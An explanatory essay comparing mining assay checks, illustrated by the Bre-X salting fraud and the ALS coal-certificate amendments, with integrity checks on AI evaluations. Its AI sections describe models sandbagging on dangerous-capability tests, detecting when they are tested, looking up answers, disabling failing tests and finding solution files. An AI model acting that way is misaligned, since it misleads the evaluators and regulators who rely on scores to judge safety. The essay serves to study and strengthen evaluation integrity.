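# Blind reference samples and independent re-runs as integrity checks on AI evaluations

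## How assay laboratories are checked and how AI evaluations compare

An assay is a laboratory measurement of how much of a metal a rock sample contains, for gold usually in grams per tonne (g/t). Mining companies decide where to dig, and investors decide what those companies are worth, largely from assays that an outside laboratory carries out on a few kilograms of rock at a time. Nobody can tell from the laboratory's certificate alone whether a number is wrong, so mining companies hide samples of known metal content among the real ones, send some material to a second laboratory, and record who handled it.

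Governments and AI companies have a similar problem with AI evaluations, which are sets of tasks used to measure what an AI model can do. A score of 70% looks the same whether the model solved the tasks, had already seen the answers, or underperformed on tasks it could do. The question is whether the miners' checks, or similar ones, would distinguish these cases.

### From core box to certificate

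Sample handling at the Rowan property, a gold project in the Red Lake district of Ontario, is fairly typical. West Red Lake Gold Mines' *Rowan Project NI 43-101 Technical Report and Preliminary Economic Assessment* (2026) describes the company's drilling there in 2022 and 2023. The rig brought up a cylinder of rock, called the core, 47.6 mm across. Geologists logged and photographed the core, marked off samples between 0.5 and 1.5 m long, and added samples of known content at a target rate of 5%. Staff then sawed the core lengthwise and always took the same side as the sample, to reduce selection bias. Where gold was visible, a geologist supervised the cutting and checked that the blade was clean afterwards. Staff put the sampled half in a zip-tied bag and stored the other half as a permanent record.

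Company staff took the bags directly to a laboratory of SGS, a commercial testing firm. The laboratory dried the rock at 105°C, crushed it until 75% passed through a 2 mm sieve, and set aside 500 g for the archive. It ground the rest into a powder, called pulp, until 85% passed through a 75-micrometre sieve. It took 50 g of this pulp for fire assay, in which molten lead collects the gold, and measured the gold by atomic absorption. It repeated the fire assay on samples above 10 g/t and weighed the gold at the end. Company staff then compared the results for the known samples with their expected values and asked for re-runs if something looked wrong.

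A metre of half-core this size weighs roughly 2.4 kg, so the result on the certificate is based on about one-fiftieth of the rock in the bag. Errors can enter each time the sample is reduced. Piercey (2014), in *Modern Analytical Facilities 2*, a review of quality control in geochemistry, writes that the early stages of preparation are often the largest potential source of contamination. Piercey also asks for a documented chain of custody, with unique tags, sealed bags and few people handling the samples.

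### What each control item measures

Precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same material agree. Accuracy is how close the measurements come to the true value, so a laboratory that reads 5% high every time is precise but inaccurate. Carry-over is material that passes from one sample to the next, for instance on a dirty crusher. (Geochemists call this contamination, a word that has a different meaning in AI.)

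A duplicate is a second portion of the same material under a different sample number, and it measures precision. A blank is a sample known to contain none of the metal, and it measures carry-over: any gold in the result came from somewhere else. A reference sample measures accuracy. Nobody knows its true grade, but several reputable laboratories have measured it repeatedly and their consensus serves as the agreed value. The laboratory's bias is then

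bias = (average reading − agreed value) ÷ agreed value,

so an average of 2.10 g/t on a reference sample with an agreed value of 2.00 g/t is a bias of +5%. Control item is the general name for any of these when a company places it among the real samples.

Repeated readings of a reference sample can show that a laboratory's measurements are precise without showing that they are accurate, as happened with drilling at Rowan in 2011. Hy Lake, which then held the property, repeatedly submitted a high-grade reference sample. The readings averaged 8.06 g/t, and two standard deviations came to 0.40 g/t, so one standard deviation was about 2.5% of the average. For the low-grade reference sample, the average was 2.43 g/t and one standard deviation was about 6.6% of it. On the scale that Piercey uses, anything up to 3% is excellent and 3 to 7% is good or very good. But the record of which certified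 materials Hy Lake used has not survived, so there is no agreed value against which to check the accuracy of either average. The low-grade series also contained one reading of 0.018 g/t, and according to the technical report, a blank may have been sent to the laboratory in place of the reference sample for one hole. Control items catch mix-ups of this kind as well as faulty measurements.

In *A Discussion on Current Quality-Control Practices in Mineral Exploration*, Simón Méndez compared the advice of consultants, technical reports and regulators on how many control items to use, and found that about 20% had practically become the industry standard. For core drilling, Simón Méndez recommends the following split.

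| Item | What it is | What it measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-core duplicate | The neighbouring quarter of the same core | Precision of the whole process, including the sampling | 2% |
| Coarse duplicate | A second split after the first crushing | Precision from the splitting onwards | 2% |
| Pulp duplicate | A second portion of the powder | Precision of the assay itself | 2% |
| Reference sample | Powder with an agreed value | Accuracy | 6% |
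| Coarse blank | Barren rock in pieces | Carry-over in crushing and grinding | 2% |
| Pulp blank | Barren powder | Carry-over in the assay | 2% |
| Check sample | A pulp that goes on to a second laboratory | Accuracy relative to that laboratory | 4% |

That makes 6% duplicates, 6% reference samples, 4% blanks and 4% check samples. The second laboratory is often called an umpire, and the batch sent to it should contain its own control items, since the umpire may be the one that is wrong.

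The placement of control samples matters as much as their number. A blank can reveal carry-over only if it follows a rich sample, so Simón Méndez recommends a pulp blank directly after one and a coarse blank after that. The pulp blank skips the crusher, so the coarse blank is still the next sample crushed after the rich one. Reference samples should resemble the real samples in composition and cover low, medium and high grades. All control samples should also be blind, meaning hidden from anyone who could treat them differently. If a laboratory can pick out the reference samples, it can take special care over them, and the company then learns little from their good results about the rest of the batch.

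Few companies do all this. Simón Méndez graded 72 projects reviewed between 2003 and 2010, put only four in the top class, and found that 24 had no regular quality control. Even at Rowan, the 24,147 samples from 2022 and 2023 would have called for about 4,800 control items and check samples, but the summary tables list 678, just under 3% of the number of samples. The entries for 2023 are all reference samples, although the text also mentions blanks. Either the tables are incomplete or the programme fell well short of the recommended scheme.

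### From model access to published score

An AI evaluator usually tests a model by sending questions to the developer's servers and getting answers back. More rarely, it receives the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and runs the model on its own machines. The evaluator then has to specify exactly what it is testing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the model's name and version, any further training, the settings, the tools and the computing budget. These details can change the result. Providers may serve nominally the same model with different capabilities, for example because one has rounded the weights to save memory.

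The most detailed guidance on items, the individual questions or tasks, is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* treats elicitation, the choice of prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability, as an experiment. Elicitation must not use the items that produce the final score, because the prompts would then fit those items too well. With a benchmark (a standard set of items) of 200 questions, an evaluator might explore by hand on 4, tune on 150 and keep 46 for the reported result.

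Some tasks also give the model tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, which it can use to cheat. Models have looked up benchmark answers online, disabled tests that their code was failing, and found solution files left in the testing environment. The guidance recommends cutting off internet access where a task does not need it, and searching the logs for cheating.

A grader then marks the answers. An answer key is enough for multiple-choice questions, but for open-ended work the grader is often another language model with a marking scheme. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, reports that in a joint exercise on AI agents, such graders frequently disagreed with human annotators and could not yet reliably replace them. The evaluator then averages the marks, ideally over several runs and with a margin of error, and someone publishes the score.

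Developers of frontier models often publish their own evaluation results in a report accompanying the release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three such reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. All three included several of the recommended details, but many others appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from every report. Outsiders can also verify little of what lies behind a score. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), none of three cloud vendors, including Amazon and Google, cryptographically signs evaluation results, so trust rests on the developer's own reporting. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype for verifiable results, but it cost 21.7 times as much as ordinary inference on graphics processors.

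### What can go wrong with the score

The highest-stakes evaluations are those for dangerous capabilities. They test whether a model could substantially help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Developers and regulators use the results to help decide whether a system is safe to deploy, so a false reading could lead them to release a dangerous system or hold back a safe one.

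Contamination inflates a model's score because the model has seen the test items or their answers before or during the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student peeking at the exam paper. Contamination is often accidental, since training data comes from the same internet where people post benchmarks. A model that sandbags scores below its real ability, either through a strategy of its own or because someone trained it to. Sandbagging on a test of dangerous capabilities is the more worrying error because it makes the model look safer than it is.

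The parties to an assay and to an evaluation line up roughly as follows.

| Role | Assay | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the measurement | Rock | Model |
| Basis of the number | 50 g of pulp | Answers to a set of items |
| Who measures | Laboratory | Evaluator, who may work for the developer |
| Who owns the object and reports the result | Mining company | Developer |
| Who relies on the result | Investor | Regulator, along with customers and the public |
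| Evidence behind the number | Assay certificate, archived core and pulp | Logs, settings and model version, if the evaluator kept them |

The match between mining investors and AI regulators is the loosest, because mining also has regulators, who tell companies what to disclose to investors. A proposed Canadian form from Saskatchewan's securities regulator, FCAA's *Form 43-101F1 Technical Report* (2025), has one item for sample preparation, analyses and security, and another for data verification. The closest AI equivalent is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

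### Three differences between rock and models

Unlike rock, a model can react to being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes models as often able to detect a test, and calls loophole-finding a leading concern among evaluation developers. Checking the model's output for remarks about being tested is not enough, since a model may respond to the cue without mentioning it. In mining, a control item has to be unrecognisable only to people, whereas in AI it may have to be unrecognisable to the evaluator, the grader and the model. Any of them could recognise an item that differs in style from its neighbours.

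The incentives also differ. A mining company gains from a high reading, so the typical fraud is salting, the addition of metal to samples, as at Bre-X, the Canadian company whose Indonesian gold find collapsed in 1997. An AI developer wants a high score on public benchmarks. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier laboratory that privately tested 27 variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best. But a developer may gain from a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, which could mean an earlier release or fewer safeguards. This motive is not evidence that any developer has acted on it, but it does affect the choice of control items. An assay laboratory that reported zero for every sample would pass every blank. To catch false low readings, an evaluator needs the equivalent of a reference sample, such as a model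 known to have the ability in question.

Finally, a model can be copied exactly, unlike a rock sample. The other half of a core is different rock, and fire assay destroys the 50 g it measures, so when two duplicates disagree, part of the difference may come from the rock itself. Two copies of the same weights are identical, so if their scores differ, the cause must be randomness in the answers or the way somebody ran or graded the test. Re-runs should therefore be more informative in AI than in mining, but this depends on the evaluator's access to the model. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator who has received unencrypted frontier weights for the purpose of protecting a benchmark. An evaluator who works through the developer's servers has to trust that the same model is answering both times, and even with the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero, the answers can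 vary because of how the provider batches requests.

### Whether anyone has tried this in AI

Parts of the scheme have appeared in AI, mostly as proposals. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to check samples. It proposes that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of submissions, flag any result outside the reported margin of error, and pass disputes to a governing body. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly suggests that a treaty verifier repeat some of a developer's own evaluations. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues for the equivalent of blanks whenever AI output is used as scientific evidence. Suppose a system picks the correct one of 100 options 90% of the time when a hypothesis is true and 1% of the time when it is false. A correct pick is then 90 times likelier if the hypothesis is true.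 If leaked answers raise the 1% to 30%, a correct pick is only 3 times likelier. The rate of correct picks when the hypothesis is false therefore has to be measured, not inferred from the number of options.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) gave language-model graders pairs of identical answers, some of them empty, to see whether they would still prefer one. It then gave them pairs with known differences in quality, because a grader that always declares a tie would pass the first test. In a pilot for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model together. A summary by Korea AISI identifies the model as Llama 3.1 405B and lists the need for matching methods among the findings. The lack of matching methods is a basic obstacle, since a reference sample has an agreed value only because several laboratories can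 measure the same thing in comparable ways.

Of the checks used in assay laboratories, blinding is the one AI evaluations have taken furthest. Trask and colleagues tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private prompts inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that encrypts its memory. Google could not see the prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. The evaluators accepted that some proprietary code remained closed to inspection. This arrangement hides the prompts from the developer but not from the model, which has to read them to answer.

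Evaluators have one rough substitute for a reference sample. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to compare a small early run with scores that the developer or others have published. But a developer's own score is a poor substitute for a reference sample's agreed value, because the developer has an interest in the outcome. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that measurement for AI risk lacks standardisation, repeatability and precision, and *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says much the same about AI evaluation as a whole.

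No known evaluation programme combines blind reference models, blanks, duplicates and an umpire the way a good drilling programme does, so the case for applying the scheme to AI rests largely on analogy. The case is probably strongest for clerical and random errors, such as a mislabelled model version or a noisy grader, where an evaluation goes wrong in much the same way as an assay. It is weaker for sandbagging, because the model under test may itself cause the error, and assayers have no experience with such samples.

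## The Bre-X fraud and why checks on the same samples missed it

In 1993 Bre-X Minerals, a small Calgary company, bought a gold prospect called Busang in Indonesian Borneo. By February 1997 it had announced 71 million ounces of gold there, and its market value peaked at about $6 billion. The zone that supposedly held most of this gold contained almost none. For about three years somebody had been adding gold to the samples on their way to the laboratory. During that time Bre-X sent material to other laboratories for checking, and their results agreed with the original ones.

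Earlier drilling at Busang had found less gold than Bre-X later reported. Westralian Resources, an Australian company, drilled 19 holes there in 1989, as described in *The Discovery of Busang, Indonesia* by Ogierman (2023), who was a geologist on the project. Most of the holes hit some gold, but in thin zones, such as 5 m at 4.29 g/t in the first hole. Bre-X's first two holes also showed little, but its third was rich, as were many later ones. One cross-section shows a Bre-X hole with 69.3 m at 7.2 g/t and a Westralian hole whose best stretch averaged 1.2 g/t. John Felderhof, who ran exploration for Bre-X, told a journalist that Westralian had drilled in the wrong places, or not deeply enough.

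### From the drill to the laboratory

Bre-X kept only a 20 cm piece of each 2 m length of core and crushed the rest, about 13 kg, whereas half of the core was kept at Rowan. Anyone who later doubted a Bre-X assay would have very little untouched rock to test. Bre-X's defenders argued that the laboratory needed a large sample because the gold was coarse and unevenly spread, and that cutting the core would make gold fall out. *Bre-X’s credibility undermined as suspicions mount* (1997), an article in the Canadian mining newspaper The Northern Miner, answers both points. Half of a 2 m length of the core weighs about 7 kg, enough for nine of the 750 g portions that the laboratory analysed. If sawing shook gold loose, drilling would already have shaken out more.

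Bre-X's geologists also sorted the core before anyone had assayed it. According to Business Standard's *Jungle Hideaway For Salting Operation*, which summarises the later audit, core they considered barren, called in-fill, stayed at Busang for preparation. Core they considered mineralised was put in plastic bags and sent by barge to Samarinda, a day and a half down the Mahakam River. It waited there for weeks, or even months according to The Northern Miner's *Falsification and misrepresentation taint Bre-X*, before a truck took it to Indo Assay Laboratories in Balikpapan. In about 4,000 cases, an in-fill sample and a mineralised sample had the same sample number.

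Investigators from Forensic Investigative Associates interviewed more than 150 witnesses and concluded that the tampering began in December 1993. According to Ogierman's summary of their report, Michael de Guzman, Bre-X's exploration manager, and Cesar Puspos, a company geologist, arranged to buy gold from a local panner and had workers at Samarinda open the sample bags and add the gold. De Guzman died in a fall from a helicopter in March 1997, just before the fraud became public. No court convicted anyone of the fraud.

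Early reports placed the crushing at Busang, while Ogierman places it at Bre-X's own facility in Samarinda. The location made little difference to the fraud, because gold dropped into a bag of uncrushed core would still end up in the powder. The Northern Miner's *Busang audit expected May 5* points out that a laboratory worker usually tips the whole bag into the crusher.

The in-fill samples invariably assayed low. In hindsight they were a useful comparison, because they came from the same holes and had not been through Samarinda. But the geologists had labelled that core barren in advance, so the low values would have seemed to confirm their judgment.

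### How little gold it took

One gram per tonne is one milligram per kilogram. To make a 13 kg sample assay at 2.5 g/t, roughly the average that Bre-X claimed for the deposit, a salter therefore needs

13 kg × 2.5 mg/kg = 32.5 mg of gold.

At 32.5 mg of gold per sample, one troy ounce (31.1 g) is enough to salt about 950 samples. Bre-X took between 25,000 and 30,000 samples from the southeast zone, the supposedly rich part of the property. Salting all of them to 2.5 g/t would have taken 26 to 31 ounces, less than a kilogram, and the in-fill needed none. That much gold was easy to get because small-scale miners on the rivers of Borneo sold it for cash.

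The number of samples nevertheless reassured experts. On 19 March 1997, Bre-X's representatives asked Graham Farquharson, the head of the Toronto consulting firm Strathcona Mineral Services, whether tainted samples could explain the Busang data. *Bre-X Collapses* (1997), in Maclean's, quotes Strathcona's recollection that the answer was "most unlikely", given how many samples there were. But thirty thousand samples between October 1993 and March 1997 come to about 24 a day, which a few people with access to a warehouse could taint.

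The harder part was deciding how much gold to put in each bag, since the grades had to make sense from one hole to the next. Strathcona concluded that the salters understood the geology of Busang very well. A commentary in The Northern Miner, *Busang criticisms led to distortion* (2002), gives an example. Rock at the surface of the southeast zone contained little gold, which Bre-X's geologists attributed to weathering. The drill results fitted this explanation, with grades falling steadily from 2.5 g/t at a depth of 20 to 25 m to less than 1 g/t at the surface. The geologist Phillip Hellman, who wrote the commentary, had also reviewed statistical studies of how the grades varied across the deposit, and thought the variation looked like that of real gold mineralisation.

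### Why the other laboratories agreed

The check samples that Bre-X sent to other laboratories were crushed rock that already contained the added gold, so an honest second laboratory would find that gold just as Indo Assay had. The salters only had to add the gold before anyone divided out the 750 g portion for assay. The checks did show that Indo Assay could measure gold correctly.

Most of the usual control items would also have passed, because reference samples and blanks added to the batch after the salting would have given their expected values. An outsider might have exposed the fraud by hiding a length of barren core in the boxes at the drill, but only if Bre-X's staff mistook it for mineralised rock and sent it to Samarinda with the rest.

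Duplicate samples came closer to exposing the fraud. The Northern Miner editorial *Fire-assay checks should be prescribed* says that their results disagreed in early 1994, when the laboratory was still using 50 g fire assays. De Guzman wrote to Felderhof proposing that the site metallurgist, Jerry Alo, find a way to get repeatable results. Bre-X then switched to using cyanide to dissolve the gold from 750 g portions, and the duplicates disagreed much less.

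A rough calculation shows why. The gold grains that consultants later found in Busang samples were mostly 0.1 to 0.4 mm across. A sphere of pure gold 0.2 mm across weighs about 0.08 mg. At 2.5 g/t, a 50 g portion contains 0.125 mg of gold, or between one and two such grains, so a single grain more or less changes the result enormously. A 750 g portion contains about 23 grains. If the grains are scattered at random, the standard deviation of the result, as a fraction of its average, is about 1/√n, where n is the average number of grains in a portion:

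| Portion | Gold at 2.5 g/t | Grains of 0.2 mm | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g | 0.125 mg | about 1.5 | about 80% |
| 750 g | 1.875 mg | about 23 | about 21% |

The larger portion made the results more repeatable but no more accurate. The Northern Miner thought the switch was a deliberate attempt to hide the salting, and wanted the Toronto Stock Exchange to make companies publish fire-assay checks alongside results from other methods. But using a larger portion is also the normal way to deal with coarse natural gold, and Felderhof maintained that duplicates from Busang had differed by as much as 100% even before Bre-X bought the property. Poor repeatability was a reason to find out where the coarse grains came from, but it could not by itself show that someone had added them.

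Agreement on average can also hide disagreement between individual samples. In March 1996 Bre-X announced that fire-assay checks had averaged only 5% to 7% higher than the cyanide results. But when geologists from Freeport-McMoRan, an American mining company, reviewed the data in 1997, they judged the check assays on crushed samples too variable to use.

Checking the same material failed again after the fraud had begun to come out. In April 1997 Kilborn, the engineering firm that had calculated the size of the deposit for Bre-X, had 475 Busang samples re-assayed. According to the chronology in Stockex (1997), a mining newsletter, two separate laboratories confirmed Bre-X's grades. *R. vs. Felderhof*, a 2007 commentary in The Northern Miner, puts the number at three, including Indo Assay, and says their results matched Bre-X's because the laboratories were honest and competent and Kilborn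 had sent them salted rock.

### The new holes

Freeport had agreed in February 1997 to take a 15% share of Busang, provided its own investigation confirmed the gold. It started by drilling four twin holes, each beginning about 1.5 m from a Bre-X hole and running in the same direction. Ogierman gives the results for two.

| Bre-X hole | Depth | Bre-X's result (g/t) | Freeport's result (g/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
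| BSSE-63 | 0–11 m | 1.80 | 0.01 |
| BSSE-63 | 25–191 m | 4.39 | 0.01 |
| BSSE-63 | 211–253 m | 3.71 | 0.01 |
| BSSE-173 | 5–145 m | 1.33 | 0.01 |

Freeport drilled seven holes in all. In sections where Bre-X had reported between 1.3 and 5.7 g/t, Freeport's assays averaged 0.06 g/t or less. Freeport tested these samples with cyanide and confirmed the results by fire assay, so the choice of method could not explain the gap. On 26 March, Freeport-McMoRan announced "insignificant amounts of gold" in its *Form 8-K* (1997), a filing with the American securities regulator. Bre-X's shares collapsed the next day.

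A twin hole samples different rock, here 1.5 m away, so it is not a strict duplicate. Gold can vary a great deal over that distance, so a disagreement about one metre of core would mean little, but it is very hard for geology to explain a disagreement along 166 m of core, with one average more than 400 times the other.

Freeport's result could still, in principle, have been a mistake or a trick. One analyst suggested that Freeport had sampled the core incorrectly, or that a third party had swapped its samples for barren rock. Another thought Freeport should have asked Bre-X how to assay the samples. Some observers suspected companies of talking the share price down before a takeover. These explanations were far-fetched, but Freeport did have a commercial interest in the outcome, so it was not an ideal judge of Bre-X's claims.

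Strathcona, which Bre-X had hired to audit both drilling programmes, took over as umpire. It drilled six more twin holes, 1,470 m in total, under close supervision and with strict measures against tampering, while Freeport monitored the work. For the first round of assays, it picked 175 samples from the parts of this core most likely to contain gold, based on Bre-X's results. A laboratory in Perth prepared the samples, and laboratories in Australia, Indonesia and Canada then analysed them by both methods. Strathcona let only one or two people at each laboratory know the actual sample numbers. It also told the laboratories to send no results until all three had finished, so it could not react to one set of results while another was still in progress.

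The three sets of results matched well. The highest fire assay was 0.3 g/t and the highest cyanide result 0.16 g/t. Choosing the most promising core strengthened the conclusion, since even that core contained almost no gold, although the same choice would seriously bias an estimate of how much gold a property contains. Strathcona saw no need to send the rest of the core to all three laboratories.

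One of the three was Indo Assay, the laboratory that had reported high grades in thousands of Bre-X samples. It reported almost no gold in the rock Strathcona supplied, which is good evidence that the fault lay in the samples. Strathcona described the assaying as "of a good standard" and attributed the gold in Bre-X's samples to a source outside the southeast zone, in conclusions that Freeport-McMoRan (1997) published on 5 May.

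### Testing the same material and taking a new sample

The checks at Busang gave different results mainly because their material came from different points between the ground and the laboratory. Comparing two results can only reveal an error that affected one and not the other. If both portions come from the same bag of salted powder, both have been salted, and comparing them can only reveal errors made after the bag was divided.

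| Check | Where its material came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assays at other laboratories | Crushed rock, after salting | Agreed with Bre-X |
| Kilborn's 475 re-assays | Crushed rock, after salting | Agreed with Bre-X |
| Barrick's tests on retained core | Core boxes, before salting | Little or no gold |
| Twin holes by Freeport and Strathcona | New holes in the ground | Almost no gold |

Tests by Barrick Gold, a much larger Canadian company negotiating for a share of Busang in late 1996, nearly exposed the fraud. Barrick obtained small pieces of the core that Bre-X had kept. According to shareholders' lawyers, 130 of 135 pieces contained no gold. Maclean's reported that other samples, which had gone through Samarinda, gave higher gold values. Barrick tried to resolve the inconsistency with Felderhof, but had to leave the site before it could do its own drilling.

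Barrick had in effect compared salted and unsalted material from the same deposit, but it is unclear why it did not conclude that there was a fraud. The Northern Miner's *Bre-X action names Barrick* offers two possible reasons. Barrick may have thought that pieces only 10 cm long were too small to give reliable results, or it may have suspected Bre-X of handing over barren pieces on purpose, because Felderhof was known to dislike Barrick. Barrick had also signed a confidentiality agreement, so publishing its results would have risked a lawsuit.

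Nobody had salted the retained core, and Barrick's results were probably right, but the suspicion about barren pieces could arise because Bre-X controlled which core existed and who could have it. An umpire therefore needs a sample that the interested party has never handled. Freeport and Strathcona got one by drilling new holes and controlling the core from the drill onwards. An evaluator who re-marks an AI developer's saved answers is in the same position as Kilborn's laboratories, because any tampering with the answers carries over into the new marks.

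New sampling is much more expensive than a second assay, so it makes sense to send most check samples to another laboratory and drill only a few twin holes. At Busang, a few were enough to expose the fraud because it was so large. If the salters had only raised real grades of 2.0 g/t to 2.5 g/t, the natural variation between neighbouring holes could have hidden the difference, and finding it would have taken many more twin holes.

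### How clear the earlier warnings were

In July 1996 the Australian metallurgical consultancy Normet reported to Bre-X that the gold grains in Busang samples were "mostly rounded with beaded outlines". Rounded grains are typical of gold worn by a river, whereas gold fresh from hard rock more often looks delicate or wiry. Normet also recovered 91% of the gold in a Knelson concentrator, which separates heavy particles from light ones. Such a high recovery suggests coarse, loose grains and is unusual for gold in hard rock. The mineralogist Roger Townend, who examined samples for Normet, found that most of the gold grains were larger than the sulphide grains around them. Gold in hard rock is usually much smaller than the sulphides and sits in or on them.

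Hellman disputes much of this. Felderhof's defence lawyers had retained him, which is a reason for some caution, but several of his points are specific. He writes in The Northern Miner's *Some new perspectives on Busang's red flags* that Townend had examined ten grains and called only one rounded and one beaded. Every grain had also been crushed and ground, which can round off gold from any source. Hellman notes that other laboratory tests on hard-rock gold have recovered more than 80%, and that a pilot plant processing 27 tonnes of Busang material recovered only 49%. In three tests with mercury, which picks up loose gold, only 10% to 20% of the gold in unweathered rock was loose. But those tests used core from the central zone, where some real gold exists, so they are weaker evidence about the southeast zone.

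In late 1996 Bre-X also commissioned an audit from MRDI, a well-known American firm, whose four reviewers included a specialist in sampling coarse gold. They reviewed sample preparation, duplicates and check assays, and rated the work "of a high industry standard". Their list of tasks included a site visit but no drilling. Kilborn's estimates of the deposit used Bre-X's own assay figures, as Kilborn stressed once the doubts became public, but many investors had taken the estimates for independent confirmation.

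The dispute reached an Ontario court, where Judge Peter Hryn acquitted Felderhof of insider trading and misleading disclosure in 2007. The Northern Miner's *Felderhof acquitted* reports that the judge found Bre-X's published estimates false but decided that Felderhof had taken reasonable care. He relied heavily on the fact that so many professionals had noticed nothing, and thought Strathcona had recognised the signs with hindsight. Farquharson still maintained that the signs should have been clear at the time.

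The Northern Miner accepted the acquittal but not the reasoning about hindsight. Before Freeport had drilled anything, two of its geologists noticed that Bre-X, the laboratory and Kilborn held databases with different numbers of samples. Kilborn could have made this check earlier, since it required only counting. Careless record-keeping could have caused the mismatch, and the rounded grains and poor repeatability also had possible innocent explanations, so none of these signs proved fraud. Drilling a new hole could have tested each explanation. The Busang fraud later helped bring about stricter disclosure rules in several countries, though Hellman doubts that any rules can stop a determined and well-planned fraud. He considers the warning signs weak but accepts that Freeport's drilling established the tampering.

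## Errors and falsification inside laboratories and how they came to light

Staff at ALS, an Australian testing company with about 15,000 employees, changed the results of genuine samples, whereas at Busang an honest laboratory had tested false ones. ALS (2020) announced that an independent investigation had found evidence that staff had manually amended about 45–50% of the certificates from its Australian coal certification unit without justification. The practice went back to 2007, when ALS bought the business, and involved laboratories in Newcastle, Mackay, Gladstone and Emerald. The unit issued about 3,000 certificates a year, according to the Newcastle Herald, and had about 40% of the Australian market for testing coal samples. If the volume was similar throughout, staff amended roughly 18,000 certificates before anyone outside found out.

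### A sound measurement and a false certificate

Power stations buy coal for its energy, so the contract price depends on net calorific value, the heat a kilogram of coal gives off when burned, measured in kilocalories per kilogram (kcal/kg). Wetter coal gives off less heat per kilogram. Most of the public detail about individual cargoes concerns TerraCom, which owns a coal mine in Queensland, and comes from a judgment of Australia's Federal Court, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v TerraCom Limited* (Jackman, 2025). ALS took samples at the port, sent TerraCom a preliminary report, and then issued a certificate of analysis, which determined the price. If the energy was below the contract minimum, the buyer could claim a discount or reject the cargo.

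In July 2018 ALS sent TerraCom a preliminary energy value of 5,364 kcal/kg for a cargo on the *Medi Matsuura*. Less than two hours later it reported 5,468 for the same cargo, which was above the contract minimum of 5,450. If the price was proportional to energy, the extra 104 kcal/kg accounted for about US$118,000 of TerraCom's invoice of about US$6.2 million.

The accounting firm PwC, which TerraCom's lawyers hired to investigate, located preliminary reports for 14 shipments. In 12 of them the value on the invoice differed from the preliminary one, and it was higher every time. If these differences were random measurement error, equally likely to go up or down, the chance of 12 increases out of 12 would be

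(1/2)¹² = 1/4,096.

Random error therefore explains the increases poorly, but they could have an innocent systematic cause. Coal can dry out between tests, and Jackman thought the preliminary testing was relatively inaccurate. Drying is less plausible when the two reports are less than two hours apart. PwC calculated that the increases added $1.15 million to invoices of about $81 million, and that buyers could have rejected four of the shipments at the lower values.

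PwC also found an email from an ALS employee to TerraCom about a cargo whose moisture and ash did not fit its energy value. The employee wrote, "Fingers crossed no umpire sample is requested". An umpire sample is a sealed portion of the coal, kept so that another laboratory can test it in a dispute.

### How the amendments came to light

*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v TerraCom Ltd (No 3)* (Jackman, 2025) sets out the facts that TerraCom agreed with ASIC, the Australian corporate regulator. Justin Williams became TerraCom's general manager for commercial matters in July 2019 and was dismissed about five weeks later. That day, he told TerraCom's chief executive and chief financial officer he was concerned that ALS was amending results in TerraCom's favour. Williams then claimed unfair dismissal, and in February 2020 the Australian Financial Review reported on the court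 documents. ALS announced the same day that it had appointed outside investigators and suspended four staff.

Others had seen some of the evidence before then without settling the matter. PwC had TerraCom's emails but could not interview anyone at ALS, because TerraCom did not want it discussing such sensitive allegations with outsiders. PwC reported that the reason for the differences could not be determined. The Australian Federal Police examined Williams's court material and thought the evidence insufficient. Only McGrathNicol, the forensic firm that worked for ALS itself, produced the figure of 45–50%, probably because it had access to the laboratory's own records.

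ALS called the amendments a very serious breach of ethical standards but gave no reason for them. It said the investigation had found no evidence of bribery. Nainan and Burton (2020) report in *Australia's ALS probe finds half of coal quality reports amended* that, according to a spokesman, the amendments had improved characteristics such as energy and moisture. Court documents for 13 TerraCom shipments showed that energy was increased by an average of 1.6%. Two of TerraCom's customers told Reuters that the changes were within acceptable tolerances, and a third was investigating. TerraCom denied the allegations and said that no customer had raised concerns about quality.

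### What accreditation missed

The four laboratories had accreditation from NATA, Australia's national accreditation body, for all or much of the affair. According to emails released by Australia's Department of Industry, Science, Energy and Resources, NATA sends experts to each laboratory for a full assessment every three years, with a surveillance visit in between. They check that the staff are competent, the equipment is calibrated and the methods are valid. They also look at some of the laboratory's reports but do not audit them forensically. NATA told the department that accreditation assumes both sides want the right answer, and that well-executed fraud is extremely difficult to detect.

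This is true of a fraud that leaves no trace. But an amended certificate differs from the measurement behind it, and comparing the two is simple if the original record survives. Suppose an auditor had picked ten certificates at random and compared each with the laboratory's own data. If 45% had been amended, the chance of picking none of them would have been

0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.25%.

The auditor would still have had to separate unjustified amendments from proper corrections, but nearly half of all certificates were affected, so the auditor would very likely have asked questions. The equivalent check for an AI evaluation is to recalculate the published score from the logs, which works only if nobody has altered the logs too.

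NATA later said it was confident that ALS's new procedures would prevent a recurrence. ALS had planned to automate more of its reporting so that its laboratory information system would control the issue of certificates. This prevents the particular method staff had used, which was editing by hand.

### What the umpire samples found

The umpire samples offered buyers a better check than the salted powder Bre-X sent to other laboratories. At ALS, results were changed after measurement, so the sealed coal was unaffected and a second laboratory could expose the difference. But buyers seem to have rarely used this check. TerraCom's chief executive, in the post since December 2018, wrote in April 2020 that he knew of no request for an umpire sample until recently.

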